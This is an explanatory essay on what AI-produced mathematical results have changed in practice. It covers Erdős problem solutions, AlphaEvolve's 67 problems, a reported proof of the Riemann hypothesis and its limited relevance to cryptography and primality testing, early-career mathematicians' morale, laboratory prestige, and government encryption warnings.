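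When a machine finds a forgotten solution, that is not evidence that it can prove new theorems. But an old proof is as useful as a new one to someone who needs the answer, and searching for an old proof usually takes less work than producing a new one.

Google DeepMind's figures suggest roughly what new solutions cost. In January one of its teams ran Gemini on 700 open problems, solved four and found old solutions to nine more. In May another team solved 9 of 353 problems for "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If that means $300 for each problem attempted, the total was about $106,000, or $12,000 per solution. No company was waiting for these solutions, though one that needed a particular theorem might pay that much. Their main users have been AI laboratories, which use Bloom's list to test their models.

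Other mathematicians have built on at least one newer result. In May 2026 OpenAI's model refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. That conjecture is about how many different sums and products a set of numbers produces. For example, pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 7 different sums and 9 different products, if a number can be paired with itself. Erdős expected that for large sets at least one of these two counts must grow very fast. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than he expected. The content of the model's result has therefore influenced other work, but so far only within mathematics.

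### The 67 problems given to AlphaEvolve

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. They mainly had it write programs that search for a good answer within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. This let one compute-heavy call to a language model start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. Preparing a problem took, on average, at most a few hours, and on one problem AlphaEvolve beat the published record for a few dollars.

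One of the problems asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. On a 3 × 3 grid whose lines wrap around at the edges, there are four directions, and the smallest such set has 7 of the 9 points. AlphaEvolve found a construction for a much more general case, Google's Deep Think model proved that it works, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean code.

The 67 problems led to two further papers by Tao, one of the four researchers. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of problems for testing AI, cites the group's online repository, and *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes the work as background. No product or company decision is known to be based on any of the 67 answers. AlphaEvolve has been more useful than these answers. Google runs its data centers with a rule that AlphaEvolve wrote,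 and other researchers have used the system to prove limits on approximation algorithms.

A new proof can also be out of date when it appears. In August 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted a proof by GPT-5 Pro about gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. It raised the maximum step size covered by a known guarantee from 1/L to 1.5/L, where L measures how sharply the function curves. But a revised version of the paper that first proved the guarantee had already reached 1.75/L, the best possible value, so nobody had a reason to use the machine's result.

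### What a year without applications proves

| Result | Date | Age in early December 2026 | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems | from October 2025 | up to 14 months | A more accurate list, which laboratories use to test AI |
| AlphaEvolve's 67 problems | November 2025 | 13 months | Two papers by Tao, and AI research |
| Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | 11 months | None found |
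| Unit distance problem | May 2026 | 6 months | Disproof of another conjecture |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 2 weeks | Removes a condition from hundreds of theorems |

The lack of practical uses is weak evidence that machine-made mathematics is useless. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 5% of theorems ever find a use and that the median wait for those is 20 years. The chance that a given theorem finds a use within one year is then

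0.05 × (1 − 2^(−1/20)) ≈ 0.17%.

We would expect 0.17 uses among 100 new theorems after a year, so seeing none is unsurprising. Even if half of all theorems eventually became useful, there would be an 18% chance of seeing no uses among 100 of them in the first year.

### The Riemann hypothesis and prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of what a proof changes when almost everyone already believed the theorem. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) points out that the proof confirms hundreds of results that assumed it. Yates expects no magical new technology, but compares the proof's practical importance to that of understanding the atom before nuclear power existed. The comparison is generous because the truth of the hypothesis surprised hardly anyone, unlike the structure of the atom, which surprised physicists.

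Many people asked whether the proof affects encryption programs, which use prime numbers. To make an RSA key, a program tries random numbers until it finds two primes. The number of tries depends on how common primes are, which mathematicians have known since 1896. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. A 2,048-bit key needs two 1,024-bit primes, for which ln x is about 710, so the program tries about 355 odd numbers for each prime.

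The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the primes can deviate from this pattern. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes* reports that there are 78,498 primes up to one million. The standard estimate is off by 130, and the hypothesis limits the error to about 550. A program that needs a few hundred tries on average to find a prime doesn't need such precision. The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg writes in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography.

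The most plausible practical use is a test for primes that Gary Miller published in 1976. To check 91, the test subtracts 1 and halves the result until it is odd, which gives 45. It then raises a chosen base to the 45th power and takes the remainder after dividing by 91. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1 or 90 for every base from 1 to 90. Base 2 gives 57, so 91 isn't prime (it is 7 × 13). Base 10 gives 90, so it doesn't show that 91 isn't prime. For numbers that allow more than one halving, the test also squares the remainder a few times.

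If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, every composite number N fails the test for some base up to 2(ln N)². For a 2,048-bit number, ln N is about 1,420, so trying about 4 million bases settles the matter with certainty. But Michael Rabin proved in 1980, without assuming the hypothesis, that at most a quarter of the bases miss a composite number. The chance that 40 random bases all miss one is therefore at most

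(1/4)⁴⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁴.

If each base takes 5 milliseconds, 40 bases take 0.2 seconds and 4 million take more than five hours. A hardware fault during those five hours is far more likely than the error that the longer test rules out.

The November proof covers the form of the hypothesis that Miller's test needs. According to Rubinstein, it covers the original hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe, for example, how primes divide among numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. It doesn't cover broader versions, such as the one for elliptic curves. So fifty years after Miller published his test, we know that it always works, but there is still no practical reason to prefer it to random bases.

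### Jobs and morale in mathematics

Machine provers have already affected mathematicians' careers. In October 2026 three graduate students at MIT published a survey of 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main results:

| Question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
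| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | lower: about 70% | higher: 9% |
| Motivation to do research | less: 77% | more: 10% |
| Getting a tenured job | harder: 76% | easier: 7% |
| Using AI for research | dislike it: 55% | like it: 31% |

The respondents answered before the Riemann proof, which has probably made them more pessimistic. But the survey may overstate their pessimism. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that the students first planned a small survey for a letter to their department about the trouble AI was causing. Worried people are more likely to fill in such a questionnaire. If those whose chances had fallen were three times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true figure would be about 44% instead of 70%. The survey also measured changes in expectations, so it doesn't show how many will leave.

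DeepTech reports that more than 60% of respondents who use AI for research pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents, or around 46 people, spend $200 a month.

Some senior mathematicians have already changed what they do. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he had stopped trying to solve them because "there is no point anymore". Jacob Tsimerman received the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI.

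Universities are still arguing about how to respond. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want hiring to depend less on published papers and more on talks, discussion and mentoring. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes a much more hostile proposal, by a mathematician named Weinreich, to reserve some jobs for people who avoid AI.

An exodus from universities could give AI companies a real advantage. Alpöge had to guide Claude toward the Riemann proof, and few people could have done that. If fewer students train as number theorists and the companies hire the best of those who remain, outsiders will find it harder to match or even judge what the companies produce.

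### Money and prestige

Prize money can't explain why laboratories work on famous problems. OpenAI reportedly spent millions of dollars on computing for the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided who, if anyone, should receive the Riemann prize. *AIAIAI.FYI's Math* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC the prize rules predate AI.

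The laboratories gain attention, and probably customers and recruits. Quanta Magazine calls the Erdős solutions "a series of PR coups" for the technology companies. Alon thinks mathematicians join AI companies partly for the pay and partly because "maybe this is where the action now is". These gains are hard to estimate because a company that wins customers after a famous proof has usually released a better model at about the same time.

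Startups are also trying to sell the ability to produce and check proofs. According to Lean's timeline, Harmonic released its prover, Aristotle, in October 2025 with an interface that other programs can use, and Axiom launched the same month. Barreto used Aristotle to check the solution to Erdős problem 728. That was good advertising, but a customer who wants proof that its payment software works has no use for a theorem about divisibility. Neither company appears to have published sales figures for machine-checked code, so the size of this market is unknown.

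### Governments and the appearance of power

The clearest government response so far is the US warning of December 2026 about weaknesses in current encryption. AIAIAI.FYI also lists, as a rumor, a Washington Post report that technology firms sped up their encryption upgrades after warnings about an unpublished AI discovery. The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that there was such a discovery.

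If an attack based on those weaknesses is practical, the people who know it have leverage from mathematics. Most of the firms that upgraded haven't seen the discovery. They acted because they believed somebody had it, so a convincing bluff could have had the same effect.

One way to separate the two kinds of leverage is to imagine that the machine had proved a different theorem, equally hard and famous. Young mathematicians would have been just as discouraged if Claude had proved the Hodge conjecture instead of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic would have received about as much attention. But the government would have had no reason to warn anyone about encryption if the unpublished discovery had concerned the flow of water. No known government decision depends on the content of the Riemann proof or of an Erdős solution.

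The two kinds of leverage also call for opposite behavior, because a laboratory gains prestige by publishing a theorem, while a code-breaker has to keep a discovery secret. Anthropic and OpenAI did some of both in their joint statement, which showed what their models could do but withheld the details.
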